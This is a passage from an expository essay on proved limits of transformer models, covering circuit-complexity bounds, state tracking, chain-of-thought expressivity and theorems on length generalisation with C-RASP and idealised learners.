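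The same paper proves that one layer is not enough to compute parity. The proof counts how many bits in a string would each change the answer if flipped, then averages that count over all strings of length *n*. For parity the average is *n*, because flipping any bit changes the answer. For any one-layer transformer, the average grows no faster than √*n* times some power of log *n*, because each head outputs a ratio of two weighted sums of the input bits, and a fixed number of such ratios can't produce an answer that changes as often as parity does. The proof doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, but the limit no longer holds once a second layer is added.

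### Shallow circuits

The best-known limit on a single pass comes from Merrill and Sabharwal, who compared transformers with circuits. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that each turn some input bits into one output bit. Its depth is the number of gates in the longest chain from input to output. A problem is in the class TC0 if circuits of one fixed depth can solve it at every input length, with the number of gates growing no faster than a fixed power of the length. These circuits may include gates that count, such as one that outputs 1 when at least half of its inputs are 1.

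Merrill and Sabharwal proved that such circuits can reproduce any single forward pass, as long as the transformer stores each number using a number of bits proportional to log *n*. For a million tokens, log₂ *n* is about 20, which is roughly enough bits to identify any position in the text. Circuits of fixed depth can add many numbers of this size, multiply them and divide them, as attention requires, so a fixed number of layers needs only a fixed depth. David Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the bound to precision far beyond what is practical.

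TC0 contains many problems, including parity, sorting, and the addition and multiplication of long numbers. Yuan and colleagues list multi-digit addition among the tasks that a fixed-depth transformer cannot compute, but a TC0 bound does not imply this, because addition is in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal also constructed a transformer that can carry out any TC0 circuit described in its prompt. The circuit does not need to be in the transformer's weights, so in terms of representation, a transformer can be capable of a task that is entirely new to it.

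### Tracking five objects

To show that a transformer cannot do something in one pass, we need a task outside TC0. The standard candidate is tracking objects as they are shuffled. Suppose five numbered balls lie in a row, and we must work out where ball 5 ends up after a long list of instructions such as "swap balls 1 and 3". Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) explain in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that this is the word problem for S5, the mathematical name for the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Following a chess game from a list of starting and finishing squares has the same structure, and so does working out what a program's variables hold after many swaps.

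With two objects, the task is parity, since the objects are back in their original order after an even number of swaps. Tasks with three or four objects are still within TC0, because their rearrangements break down into stages that a circuit can handle by counting. Rearrangements of five objects don't break down this way.

David Barrington proved in 1989 that tracking five objects as they are shuffled is enough to encode every problem in NC1, the class of problems that circuits can solve when each gate has two inputs and the depth grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses shuffles as its test case for this reason. If TC0 circuits could track five objects, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. Most specialists believe that the classes differ, but according to Merrill and colleagues, nobody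 had proved this as of 2024, or even that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC0. The claim that one pass cannot track five objects at every length therefore depends on the unproved assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ.

The permanent of a square table of numbers is an unconditional example, but it doesn't help the sceptic much. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent is outside a slightly stricter version of TC0, and Yuan and colleagues report that transformers also fall within that version. To compute the permanent, you choose one number from each row so that no two share a column, multiply them, and add up the products for every possible choice. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ choices. The number of steps still grows exponentially with the size of the table when you use the known shortcuts, so people can't compute large permanents either.

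The limit on shuffles depends on the unproved conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ, but that gap in the argument may not last. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that in November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic produced proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that do arithmetic. An OpenAI proof of a lower bound on the work needed to multiply matrices surprised him even more, because he had not expected such a bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Neither result shows that TC0 and NC1 differ, but conjectures of this kind no longer look out of reach.

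A better objection is that the theorem would show that a network with a fixed number of layers eventually fails as the input grows, but wouldn't show at what length. We can work out the result of *n* swaps by combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about log₂ *n* rounds. A million swaps, about as many as would fit in a very large context window, need 20 rounds. If a transformer spent three layers on each round, 60 layers would be enough. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their results apply only to large enough inputs and don't rule out practical transformers solving hard problems when *n* is small.

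Merrill and colleagues proved the same limit for the main state-space models, a rival design to transformers. Recurrent networks, an older design, can track five objects with one layer, but they have to process tokens one after another, passing a running state from each to the next. Transformers process all the tokens of a training text at once, which is a large part of why companies can train them on so much text. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any design this parallel will have similar limits.

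### Composing two facts in one layer

Another kind of proof is based on how much information can reach the position that gives the answer. In an example from Quanta Magazine, a model reads that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas was born on April 15, 1771, and is asked for the birth date of Frédéric's father. To answer, it must compose two functions, one from people to their fathers and one from fathers to their birth dates.

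Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 2024 that a one-layer transformer fails to answer questions like "When was this person's father born?" once the prompt covers enough people. The prompt lists the fathers of *n* people, then the birth dates of *n* possible fathers, and ends with a question about one person. In a single layer, the query at the last position depends on the question alone. The network hasn't yet identified the father, so it can't direct its attention to his birth date.

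The list of birth dates therefore has to reach the last position as a summary that would serve for any father. Each head contributes a weighted sum of values, which is a list of *d* numbers, and the total of the weights, which is one more number. With *H* heads and *p* bits per number, the summary has *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits. If each of *n* fathers can have any of *n* dates, recording all the dates takes *n* log₂ *n* bits. The layer must give some wrong answers whenever

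*H*(*d* + 1)*p* < *n* log₂ *n*.

For a layer with 32 heads, dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers, the left side is 32 × 129 × 16 = 66,048 bits. The right side exceeds this when *n* reaches about 5,300. With 53,000 people and randomly chosen dates, the summary can hold only about 8% of the information needed, so most answers must be wrong.

This result meets several of the requirements for a useful proof, because it relies on no conjecture, gives an explicit size, and concerns a task that people do with a reference book. But it applies only to transformers with one layer, and large language models have dozens. The argument fails with a second layer, because the network can fetch "Nicolas" in the first layer and use that name as the query in the second. A one-layer network can also get around the limit by writing the name down and running another pass.

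Longer compositions take more layers. In December 2024, Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved an unconditional bound for many-layer transformers in which each position can use information only from earlier ones, as in most language models. To compose *L* functions in sequence, a network with *L* layers needs a width (the amount of information each position can hold) that grows as a power of the input length. With one more layer, the required width is exponentially smaller. So for every such network, there is a composition that it can't do in one pass but that a slightly deeper network can.

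### Depth that grows with the input

The depth a task requires can grow very slowly as its input grows. One example is deciding whether two points in a network are connected by a chain of links. Following a path of 1,000 links one at a time takes 1,000 steps. A faster method starts by finding, for every point at once, which points are one link away. It then combines those results to find which points are within two links, then four, then eight, so ten doublings are enough to cover the path.

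Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues, in *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms*, proved that a transformer can use this kind of parallelism. They treat each position as a small computer with limited memory and each layer as a round of messages between them. This lets them convert known algorithms for such machines into transformers. Connectivity needs a number of layers proportional to log *N*, where *N* is the size of the input, and a width that grows as *N*^ε, with ε > 0 as small as we like. Finding shortest paths seems harder, since their construction also uses logarithmic depth but its width grows slightly faster than √*N*.

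They also proved that connectivity cannot be done with fewer layers at that width if a conjecture about parallel computers is true. They proved without any conjecture that a single layer can do it only if the width multiplied by the number of heads grows almost in proportion to the input. One narrow layer is enough to count the links or check whether a particular link exists.

Sanford and colleagues allow the feed-forward part of each layer to compute any function, which they acknowledge exaggerates what a transformer can do. This assumption strengthens their lower bounds and makes their constructions less realistic, though they argue that their methods need only modest computation at each position.

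Because the number of layers needed grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem, doubling the layers roughly squares the size that a construction like this can handle. If 20 layers are enough for 1,000 points, 40 are enough for a million. A fixed network still fails in one pass once the problem is large enough. Some researchers avoid that by running the same layers repeatedly, which adds depth without adding weights. A theorem about fixed depth would not cover such a looped transformer, and a sceptic would have to decide whether it still counts as a transformer.

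### What written steps add

Chain of thought adds depth in a similar way. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their theorem doesn't cover models that use their own earlier output.

How much this helps depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input.

| Length of the chain | What a transformer can represent |
|---|---|
| No written steps | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log *n* | Still only problems in TC0 |
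| Proportional to *n* | Every task that needs only a fixed, finite memory, including tracking five objects |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Every problem solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Everything that a computer can compute |

Yuan and colleagues describe the gains from logarithmic chains as modest. The gains are limited because a circuit can check every possible chain at once. If a model writes ten binary digits before it answers, for example, only 1,024 chains are possible. A circuit can test in parallel whether the model would have written every digit in each chain, then take the answer from the one chain that passes. When the vocabulary is fixed and the chain grows as log *n*, the number of possible chains grows only as a fixed power of *n*, and the circuit stays within TC0. In practice, that power can be very large. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 give 10¹⁰⁰ possible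 chains, so even a short chain may be far more useful to a real model than the table suggests.

A transformer can follow the shuffle with a chain of thought whose length is proportional to the input's. It writes down the order of the five balls after each swap, just as it can write a running answer for parity. The same method works for any process with a fixed number of possible states.

With longer chains, a transformer can imitate a general circuit by writing the output of one gate at a time and looking up the values that feed into each new gate. Yuan and colleagues cite a proof that *T* written steps are enough for any circuit with *T* gates, even with a fixed number of layers and low precision. Every problem solvable in polynomial time has circuits whose size is a fixed power of *n*, so chains of that length are enough to solve it. Transformers with chains of polynomial length can't solve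 any other problems, because each pass takes polynomial time and there are only polynomially many passes.

Yuan and colleagues also describe a proof that a single transformer of fixed size can carry out any computation if the prompt contains a suitable program, using a chain of thought about as long as the computation. These results show that suitable weights exist. Haotian Ye, who worked on one of the early proofs about chain of thought, cautioned in Quanta Magazine that real models won't necessarily solve such problems. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) treats learning chains that extend to longer problems as a separate matter.

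### How many steps a task needs

If enough steps remove the limit, a sceptic might try to prove that some tasks need too many. The counting argument already gives a lower bound for tracking five objects. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the chain must grow faster than log *n*, because a shorter one would put the task in TC0.

Amiri and colleagues proved stronger bounds in 2025 for transformers with hard attention. Parity, for instance, requires a chain of thought that grows roughly in proportion to the string, so these networks can't do much better than the obvious method of one step per bit. Hahn's argument makes this plausible, because each pass can draw on only a few bits and each written token records only a little, so the model has to work through the whole string.

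But soft attention can compute parity with no written steps, as the constructions above show, so the bound depends on the form of attention and is weak evidence of how difficult parity is. The bound may still predict how much a model has to write when soft attention does no better than hard attention in practice, as when training fails to find the networks that compute parity. Because deployed models use soft attention, the bound can't rule out a shorter method for them.

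For soft attention, strong lower bounds on chain length would be hard to prove. If a transformer can imitate any computation with a chain about as long as the computation, a task that needs a very long chain must also need a very long computation on an ordinary machine. Theorists have few proofs that everyday problems need such long computations. Such a proof would also apply to a person working with pen and paper, who also computes one step at a time.

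### Counting possible outputs

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* that most long sequences are inaccessible to a transformer, even with unlimited context and computing time. They call a sequence accessible if some prompt makes the model produce it when the model always chooses the most likely next token.

The proof counts prompts that the network can tell apart. Meyer and colleagues allow "soft" prompts, which are lists of numbers fed directly into the network in place of tokens. Suppose a prompt has *m* of these lists, each with *d* numbers. Let *r* be the largest size that the lists can have and ε the smallest difference that the network can register. The network can then distinguish at most (1 + 2*r*/ε)^(*dm*) prompts, and it can't produce more outputs than that. With a vocabulary of |*V*| tokens, there are |*V*|ⁿ sequences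 of length *n*, which is a larger number once *n* exceeds

*m* · *d* ln(1 + 2*r*/ε) / ln |*V*|.

Past that length, the share of sequences that the model can produce shrinks exponentially.

They tested the prediction by freezing pretrained models and tuning one to five lists of numbers until the model reproduced a given text exactly. This nearly always worked up to a critical length and then failed abruptly. The critical length grew in proportion to the number of lists, as the theorem predicts, and was greater for passages from books than for random tokens. For the book passages, the simplest version of the formula overestimated the growth by a factor of 7.8 to 20.4, depending on the model. A refined version reduced this to between 4.6 and 10.8, which is impressive for a prediction made almost entirely from the geometry of the network's internal numbers.

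The theorem has a serious weakness as an argument about reasoning. Any procedure that gives one output for each input has at most as many outputs as inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens and 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of 2,000 tokens, so even a perfect mathematician who gave one 2,000-token proof for each 1,000-token problem would leave almost every possible string unwritten. Nearly all of those strings are gibberish. To establish a limit on reasoning, the theorem would have to show that the missing strings include answers that people need.

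No such simple count applies to prompts of unlimited length. The claim about them relies on a stronger assumption, which Meyer and colleagues acknowledge is not trivial. They treat a prompt as a mixture of token vectors and assume that the network can't distinguish two mixtures that differ by less than some fixed amount. Changing one token among a million changes the mixture by about a millionth, so if the prompt is long enough, the network can't detect the change. This is Hahn's 1/*n* effect combined with fixed precision. The proofs about chain of thought avoid it by letting either the precision or the number of values at each position grow slowly with the length.

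Meyer and colleagues also trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens and found that accuracy fell sharply on longer strings. The theorem predicts a sharp fall at some length, but this experiment can't show that the limit described by the theorem caused the fall, because a generalisation limit could produce the same result.

### The restrictions that a proof needs

Every limit described here depends on some restriction on the transformer. It can't compute parity with hard attention or a single layer. It probably can't track five objects at every length in one pass. It can't produce almost any long output if it can't distinguish small enough differences. With soft attention, a chain of any length, enough context to hold it, and precision that grows slowly with the text, a transformer can represent every computation, so the only impossible tasks left are those that no computer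 can do, such as the halting problem. A proof based only on what a transformer can represent will therefore rule out very little unless it restricts the number of steps, the precision or the context.

Such restrictions can be reasonable, since real machines are finite. A common 16-bit number format spaces the numbers between 0.5 and 1 about 0.0005 apart. If a parity network stored the fraction *k*/*n* in one such number, it would start to confuse neighbouring counts on strings of more than about 2,000 bits. The network could spread the count over several numbers, but a theorem could cover that case too. Context windows are also finite. If a task needed *n*² written tokens, a window of a million tokens would be too short once *n* passed about 1,000. Bounds like these would be explicit and would apply to actual systems.

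The thresholds would also change as the systems changed. Doubling the context window would raise the second threshold by about 40%, and storing intermediate results in a file could remove it. People have comparable limits. Few could follow a thousand swaps in their heads, but we don't usually conclude that they can't reason about shuffles, because they can write the positions down. A sceptic who relies on a restricted proof has to explain why the restriction is fair to the model when we would let a person use paper.

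None of these theorems depends on a model's training data. The claim that transformers cannot reason beyond their training data is mostly about tasks that a transformer could do with the right weights, which training may not produce. Proving that claim would require a theorem about what transformers learn.

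## Proofs about generalising to longer problems

The theorems that come closest to proving a limit on generalisation are about length. Researchers take a task with a definite rule, suppose a learner has been given the right answer to every input up to some length, and try to prove whether it will also be right on longer inputs. The short examples alone don't determine how it will answer longer ones, so any proof needs an assumption about which rules transformers tend to learn. Current theory assumes they tend to learn rules that work by counting.

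### Rules that only count

In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that a transformer will probably generalise to longer problems if one short program solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program. They wrote the programs in RASP-L, a simple language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. The language has no loops, because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. In one experiment, they trained models to count from one number to another, so that "2, 5" leads to "2, 3, 4, 5". Models trained on sequences of up to 60 numbers were almost perfect on sequences of 150.

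The conjecture was a poor basis for proving failure, because RASP-L had no complete formal definition and nobody could prove that a task had no RASP-L program. C-RASP, which Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024, is precise enough for that. A C-RASP program can count how many positions so far meet some condition, add and subtract counts, compare them, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". It needs three lines to decide whether a string of *n* bits has at least as many ones as zeros:

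```
ones(i)  = number of 1s up to position i
zeros(i) = number of 0s up to position i
accept   = ones(n) ≥ zeros(n)
```

An attention head can do this sort of counting by spreading its attention evenly, as in Chiang and Cholak's parity network. A program can also count the results of earlier comparisons. The next one checks that brackets match and are never nested more than four deep:

```
open(i)   = number of "(" up to position i
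close(i)  = number of ")" up to position i
bad(i)    = close(i) > open(i), or open(i) > close(i) + 4
errors(i) = number of positions up to i where bad is true
accept    = errors(n) = 0 and open(n) = close(n)
```

The string "())(" has two opening and two closing brackets, but by the third position there are more closing brackets than opening ones, so the program rejects it. The program has depth two, because `errors` is a count that depends on other counts.

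C-RASP can't express parity. A program can count the ones, but it can only compare that count with other counts and with constants, and no fixed set of comparisons separates all the odd numbers from all the even ones. A stronger version, which I will call positional C-RASP, can also look back a fixed number of places and tell odd positions from even ones. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* that this version can't express parity either. Nor can it decide whether the last non-blank symbol in a string of *a*'s, *b*'s and blanks is a *b*, though that task looks even easier. The program would have to find the most recent letter at any distance, and counts don't record the order of the letters.

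Copying a string that may contain repeated passages is also impossible in positional C-RASP. Huang and colleagues proved that if a text is split between two people, the one with the first half can send the other everything needed to continue the program on the second half, in a message whose length grows only as the logarithm of the text's length. The message can be this short because it needs only a fixed number of counts. Ten counts between 0 and 1,000 have about 10³⁰ possible combinations, but there are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 bits, so the message can't identify the string to be copied. Adding long numbers is also impossible, since adding zero to a number amounts to copying it.

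### The idealised learner

Huang and colleagues then proved how an idealised learner would perform on such tasks. For each length *n*, the learner considers transformers with room for *n* symbols and keeps those that are right on every input up to length *n*/2. From these it picks one whose complexity is within 1/*n* of the lowest possible. The complexity score adds up the number of layers and heads, the precision of the numbers, the size of the weights, and how much positions attend to each other purely because of where they are. The last term discourages arbitrary behaviour at distances that never came up in training.

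If positional C-RASP can express the task, then for all large enough *n*, a learner trained on inputs up to length *n*/2 picks a transformer that is right on every input up to length *n*. One algorithm of fixed complexity solves the task at every length, so the learner never has to choose one much more complex, which leaves only finitely many candidates. Each wrong candidate makes its first mistake at some length. Once the training inputs are long enough to expose all of these mistakes, only correct algorithms are left.

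No real training run looks much like this. For *n* = 100, the learner is given every string of up to 50 bits, more than two quadrillion in total, and fits them all perfectly. It can also use a wider network as *n* grows. Huang and colleagues defend the complexity score by pointing out that, in wide networks, the random weights that training usually starts from already tend to keep purely positional attention small.

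Huang and colleagues' better defence is that the theory predicts what ordinary training does. They trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on lengths of 101 to 150. One set of tasks came from 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise. They found positional C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four had none. The transformers generalised on the 13 and failed on the four. They also generalised when copying strings without repeated symbols, but not strings with them. Huang and colleagues chose training settings that gave good results up to length 100, which gave the models some help on longer inputs. The models still failed where the theory predicted failure.

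The theorem guarantees success on tasks that positional C-RASP can express, but it doesn't rule out success on others. To prove failure, Huang and colleagues had to allow test inputs that may be far more than twice as long as the training inputs, and to use a class of tasks that contains positional C-RASP and may be larger. For any task outside that class, some pairing of training lengths with test lengths makes the learner pick a wrong transformer infinitely often. Huang and colleagues leave open whether a transformer could in principle length-generalise on a task that has no C-RASP program.

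The proved failures apply to the idealised transformer learner, and a learner with another inductive bias may succeed on the same data. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) considers a learner that looks for the smallest finite-state machine that fits the data. If the true machine has *c* states, the learner needs to see strings only up to length 2*c* − 2. Parity takes two states, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far", so this learner gets parity right at every length after seeing the seven strings of at most two bits. The idealised transformer learner fails because of how it measures simplicity. Transformer weights that compute parity exist, so these theorems would not rule out a transformer learning it if real training could be made to favour small state machines.

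### Two nearly identical languages

The 17 regular languages were a small test, partly because nobody had a general method for deciding which ones C-RASP can express. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) found one for the version without positional information in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*. They proved that this version can express exactly the regular languages built from bounded-depth bracket checks, where each check can use the results of earlier ones. Their procedure decides whether a language qualifies in time polynomial in the size of a table of how its strings combine.

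The classification can separate languages that look almost the same. For example, one language contains all strings made by joining copies of *ab* and *bbaa*, and another uses *ab* and *aabb* instead. C-RASP can express the first but not the second, and transformers trained on both generalised to longer strings only on the first.

A running score shows why. It rises by 1 for each *a* and falls by 1 for each *b*, so it returns to zero after every complete block. In the language with *bbaa*, the score can be −1 after the first *b* of a block, when the next letter must be *b*, or after *bba*, when the next letter must be *a*. A program can tell these apart by counting how often a *b* has brought the score to −1 and how often a *b* has brought it to −2. The first count is one higher than the second after *b* and equal to it after *bba*, however many blocks came before.

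In the language with *aabb*, a score of 1 can mean that the current block so far is *a*, which either letter may follow, or *aab*, which only *b* may follow. The matching counts are how often an *a* has brought the score to 1 and how often an *a* has brought it to 2. Each *ab* block widens the gap between these counts by one, because it adds only to the first. After 100 *ab* blocks, the gap is 101 if the current block so far is *a* and 100 if it is *aab*. After 101 *ab* blocks, those gaps are 102 and 101. A gap of 101 could therefore mean either state, and the program can't distinguish them without the number of *ab* blocks so far.

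Yang, Veseli and colleagues tested the classification on 125 regular languages. For each, they trained small transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols to report the state of the corresponding machine at every step, then tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed close to perfect on languages that C-RASP can express and fell quickly on the others. The pattern held with ten times as much training data on the 100 languages they tried, and with training strings of up to 200 symbols on a second set of 50 more complicated languages.

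For each language, they chose the settings that did best on the longest test strings, tried up to 1,000 random starting points to get five runs that were perfect at the training lengths, and put the best run in the main results. This makes the successes look a little better than a typical run would, but it also makes the failures more convincing. The averages over the runs that were perfect at the training lengths show the same division between successes and failures.

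The experiment also corrected a more pessimistic result from 2025, when Jiaoda Li and Ryan Cotterell suggested that transformers consistently fail on every regular language outside a smaller class. According to Yang, Veseli and colleagues, only three of the languages in that study were outside the smaller class but within C-RASP. They tested many more such languages and found that models generalised to ten times the training length, although the two studies also trained their models on different kinds of task.

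Yang, Veseli and colleagues removed positional encodings and put a separator after every symbol, so that a model couldn't answer by looking only at the latest symbol. In this setting, deciding whether a string ends in *b* is classed as beyond C-RASP, although an ordinary transformer can do it by reading the last token. They argue that a system that really tracks a state should cope with irrelevant symbols in between. That requirement is fair, but the resulting classification describes a restricted kind of transformer. They didn't test any large language models.

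### How long the training examples must be

The guarantee for the idealised learner holds beyond "some length", which could be 20 symbols or more than any computer can store. A much older result has the same weakness. In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that if you can list all the candidate rules, a learner that always returns the first rule on the list that fits the data will eventually settle on a correct one. The proof covers almost any set of rules, including everything that transformers with limited precision can compute, with or without a chain of thought, but it gives no idea of how long the learner will take to settle.

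Chen and colleagues looked for bounds on training length that could be calculated from the complexity of the rule. For one-layer C-RASP programs, they proved that a training length that grows as the square of the program's largest constant is enough. For a restricted class of two-layer programs, the sufficient length is a power of that constant, and the exponent grows with the number of heads.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no such bound exists for C-RASP in general, even at depth two. Suppose a formula took the size of a program and gave a sufficient training length *N*. Any two programs of that size that follow different rules would have to disagree on some string of at most *N* symbols, because otherwise no learner could tell from the data which one was right. We could then find out whether a program ever accepts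 anything by comparing it, on all strings up to length *N*, with a program that rejects everything.

But a C-RASP program can encode equations in whole numbers. For the equation *x* × *y* = *z*, it accepts strings like this one:

```
xxx zzz y ZZZ Y zzz y ZZZ Y
```

There are three *x*'s, two small *y*'s and six small *z*'s, and 3 × 2 = 6. At every small *y*, the program checks that the small *z*'s so far outnumber the capital ones by exactly the number of *x*'s. At every capital *Y*, it checks that the two counts are equal. Together with a check on the order of the letters, this forces every block of *z*'s to be as long as the block of *x*'s, so the total number of small *z*'s is the product. Joining such strings together lets one program handle a whole system of equations, and it accepts some string exactly when the system has a solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that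 no algorithm can decide for every system whether it has a solution, which settled David Hilbert's tenth problem. The formula for *N* therefore can't exist.

This doesn't contradict the earlier bound for two layers, because the programs that Chen and colleagues studied can't compare counts with constants. The bracket program makes such a comparison when it allows a depth of four.

The result applies to transformers that calculate attention more precisely as the input gets longer. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that there is a bound if the network stores every number with fixed precision, as real machines do, but it is exponential in the size of the network. Some rules need examples that long. For example, a one-layer network can represent the rule "accept if there are at least 2²⁰ *a*'s" with about 20 bits of precision, but the rule gives the same answer as "always reject" on every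 string of fewer than 2²⁰ (1,048,576) symbols.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues reason that if learning is this hard with perfect data and perfect optimisation, it must be at least as hard in practice. That is right when two rules agree on all the training data, because the data can't show any learner which one is correct. The same applies to a person who had seen only shorter strings, who couldn't know about the threshold of 1,048,576 unless somebody told them. The theorem is about what any learner, not just a transformer, can infer about an unknown rule from examples.

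It is also a worst-case result, and many useful rules need only short examples. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest that the need for extremely long strings may help explain why length generalisation always declines eventually in experiments. This may be true of some tasks, but it can't be the whole explanation for parity, because a learner with the right inductive bias needs only seven short strings.

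### A barrier for written reasoning

The results so far cover models that answer without writing out their steps. A chain of thought lets a transformer represent every computation, but this doesn't guarantee that it can learn to extend such chains beyond the lengths it trained on. Kraus and colleagues proved that, with standard positional encodings and a fixed vocabulary, most of the power added by a chain of thought disappears once the idealised learner has to guarantee length generalisation.

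The theorem covers chains of thought in which a positional C-RASP program determines each next token from the text so far. If a yes-or-no task has such a chain, however long, then the task is in TC0, the class that limits what a single forward pass can compute.

The proof again uses the message between two people, but now one person holds the question and the other writes the whole chain of thought. The writer needs only a fixed number of counts from the question, including their values at its last few positions. For questions of length *N*, the number of possible messages is at most a fixed power of *N*. A TC0 circuit can calculate the counts and look up the final answer in a table with one entry per possible message. However many steps the writer takes, they can't add any information about the question that wasn't in the message.

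Tracking the five shuffled objects is probably outside TC0. To write the new order after each swap, the model has to find the next instruction, wherever it is in the question, but a handful of totals doesn't contain the order of a thousand instructions. Kraus and colleagues conclude that for any task outside TC0, there is some choice of longer test lengths for which the idealised learner will go wrong at infinitely many training lengths. Their theorem covers models with learned positional encodings or none, and they expect models with the rotating encodings that many language models use to fail in the same way.

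The barrier does not stop a model from learning parity with a chain of thought, because parity is in TC0. It does affect which chain will work. The usual running answer requires the model to find each bit in turn. Kraus and colleagues give a chain that never has to find a particular bit. For the input 1101, the model writes

```
E  O  E  O  [separator]  O  [end]
```

where E stands for even and O for odd. It always starts with E, the right answer for zero ones, and then keeps alternating. At each step it compares the number of E's and O's written so far with the number of ones in the input. The input has three ones, so the model stops after the fourth letter, writes the separator and copies the last letter as its answer, which is "odd". A C-RASP program can do all of this, because it only has to compare two counts and look back one or two places.

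### Signposts and a log of changes

Kraus and colleagues put a unique "signpost" token after each symbol of the input to help the model keep its place, much as a person copying a long number might keep a finger on the current digit. To return to a symbol, the model looks for a token that matches the signpost it has just written. Each training example starts from a random point in the list of signposts, so training also covers the ones needed for longer inputs.

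Signposts don't solve the problem of finding the most recent value. A long calculation may change the same item many times, and C-RASP can't determine which change came last. Kraus and colleagues therefore have the model log each change together with the old value, so that it can find the current value by counting changes, without knowing their order. If an item starts at 0 and the log records three changes from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0, the current value must be 1.

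They used these two devices to prove that a chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The signposts label the cells of the tape. For a machine with one tape, the chain's length is at most a fixed multiple of the machine's running time plus the length of the input. Once the training inputs are long enough, an extended version of the idealised learner is guaranteed to generalise on these chains, even to far longer test inputs. The result requires the number of signposts to grow with the problem. A real model has a finite vocabulary, but its context window is also finite, and it would need only about half as many signposts as the window has positions. A window of a million tokens would require about 500,000 extra tokens in the vocabulary.

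To test the idea, Kraus and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million parameters on problems up to length 30 or 50, then tested them on problems up to twice as long.

| Task | Ordinary chain of thought | With the new format |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | Fails beyond the training lengths | Robust up to twice the training length with the alternating chain |
| Evaluating logical formulas | Generalises poorly | Clearly better with signposts |
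| Tracking five shuffled objects | Generalises poorly | Works up to about 1.7 times the training length with signposts, and better still with logged changes |

These results come from the best three runs for each format, which Kraus and colleagues chose using problems that included some longer than those in training. The comparison is still informative because they chose the runs for the ordinary format in the same way. But doubling the length is far short of the unlimited generalisation in the theorem, and they say that getting ordinary training to achieve this reliably remains an open problem.

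The formats also helped three pretrained language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, without further training. Kraus and colleagues used ordinary numbers as signposts and showed each model five worked examples. Accuracy on logical formulas and shuffles generally improved, and the gains tended to be larger on longer problems. In another test, the models had to give the final values of variables in code without reasoning first. They did much better when comments in the code recorded each change with its old and new values.

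### How close this comes to a proved limit

These theorems meet some requirements that the results about representation don't. They concern what a learner does after training on short examples, and they depend on a bias that is meant to be specific to transformers. The result about chain of thought covers models that reason in writing, as deployed models do. The tasks include copying a string and keeping track of shuffled objects, which people can do with pencil and paper. The proofs for copying and single-pass parity need no unproved conjecture, but the barrier for shuffles depends on TC0 and NC1 being different.

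These proofs don't establish when or how often the failures happen. A theorem that the learner fails for some choice of test lengths gives no specific length *n*₀ to compare with a context window. The proofs also count a transformer as wrong at a given length if it gets a single string of that length wrong. The experiments show frequent errors at lengths just beyond those used in training, but only for particular small models, and that evidence can't be treated as part of the proof.

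The barrier also depends on format. Signposts remove it, and Kraus and colleagues cite work by Hongjian Jiang and others that overcomes it with a specially designed positional encoding. Models can also avoid long texts by working in segments and summarising as they go, as they do to solve Sudoku puzzles in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026). Test segments are about as long as training segments, while the total amount of reasoning varies by orders of magnitude. This is easier than true length generalisation, but it may be enough for a practical system. A proof that ruled out reasoning on longer problems would have to cover models that use summaries or signposts too.

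A sceptic could reply that people should not have to redesign the format for every new task, and that a system that reasons would find a good one itself. This is a reasonable objection to the experiments with small models, where researchers supplied the format. But it is a different claim from the theorem, which takes the chain's format as given and does not cover whether a model could discover a better one.

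Most importantly, the theorems are about an idealised learner that nobody uses. A proof that it fails doesn't automatically apply to transformers trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps. Ordinary training uses a tiny sample of the possible strings and doesn't minimise the complexity score, so it could do worse than the idealised learner on some tasks and better on others. The close match in the experiments is good evidence that both tend towards similar solutions when small transformers are trained from scratch. To prove this, someone would have to show which solutions gradient descent finds.

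## Proofs about what training can find

Some limits apply to every learner, whatever its design. For example, one rule might accept three-bit strings with an odd number of 1s, and another might accept those with exactly one 1. The rules agree on every string except 111, which only the first accepts. A learner that has seen the right answers for the other seven strings can't tell from them which rule is correct, and any answer it gives for 111 will be wrong under one of the rules.

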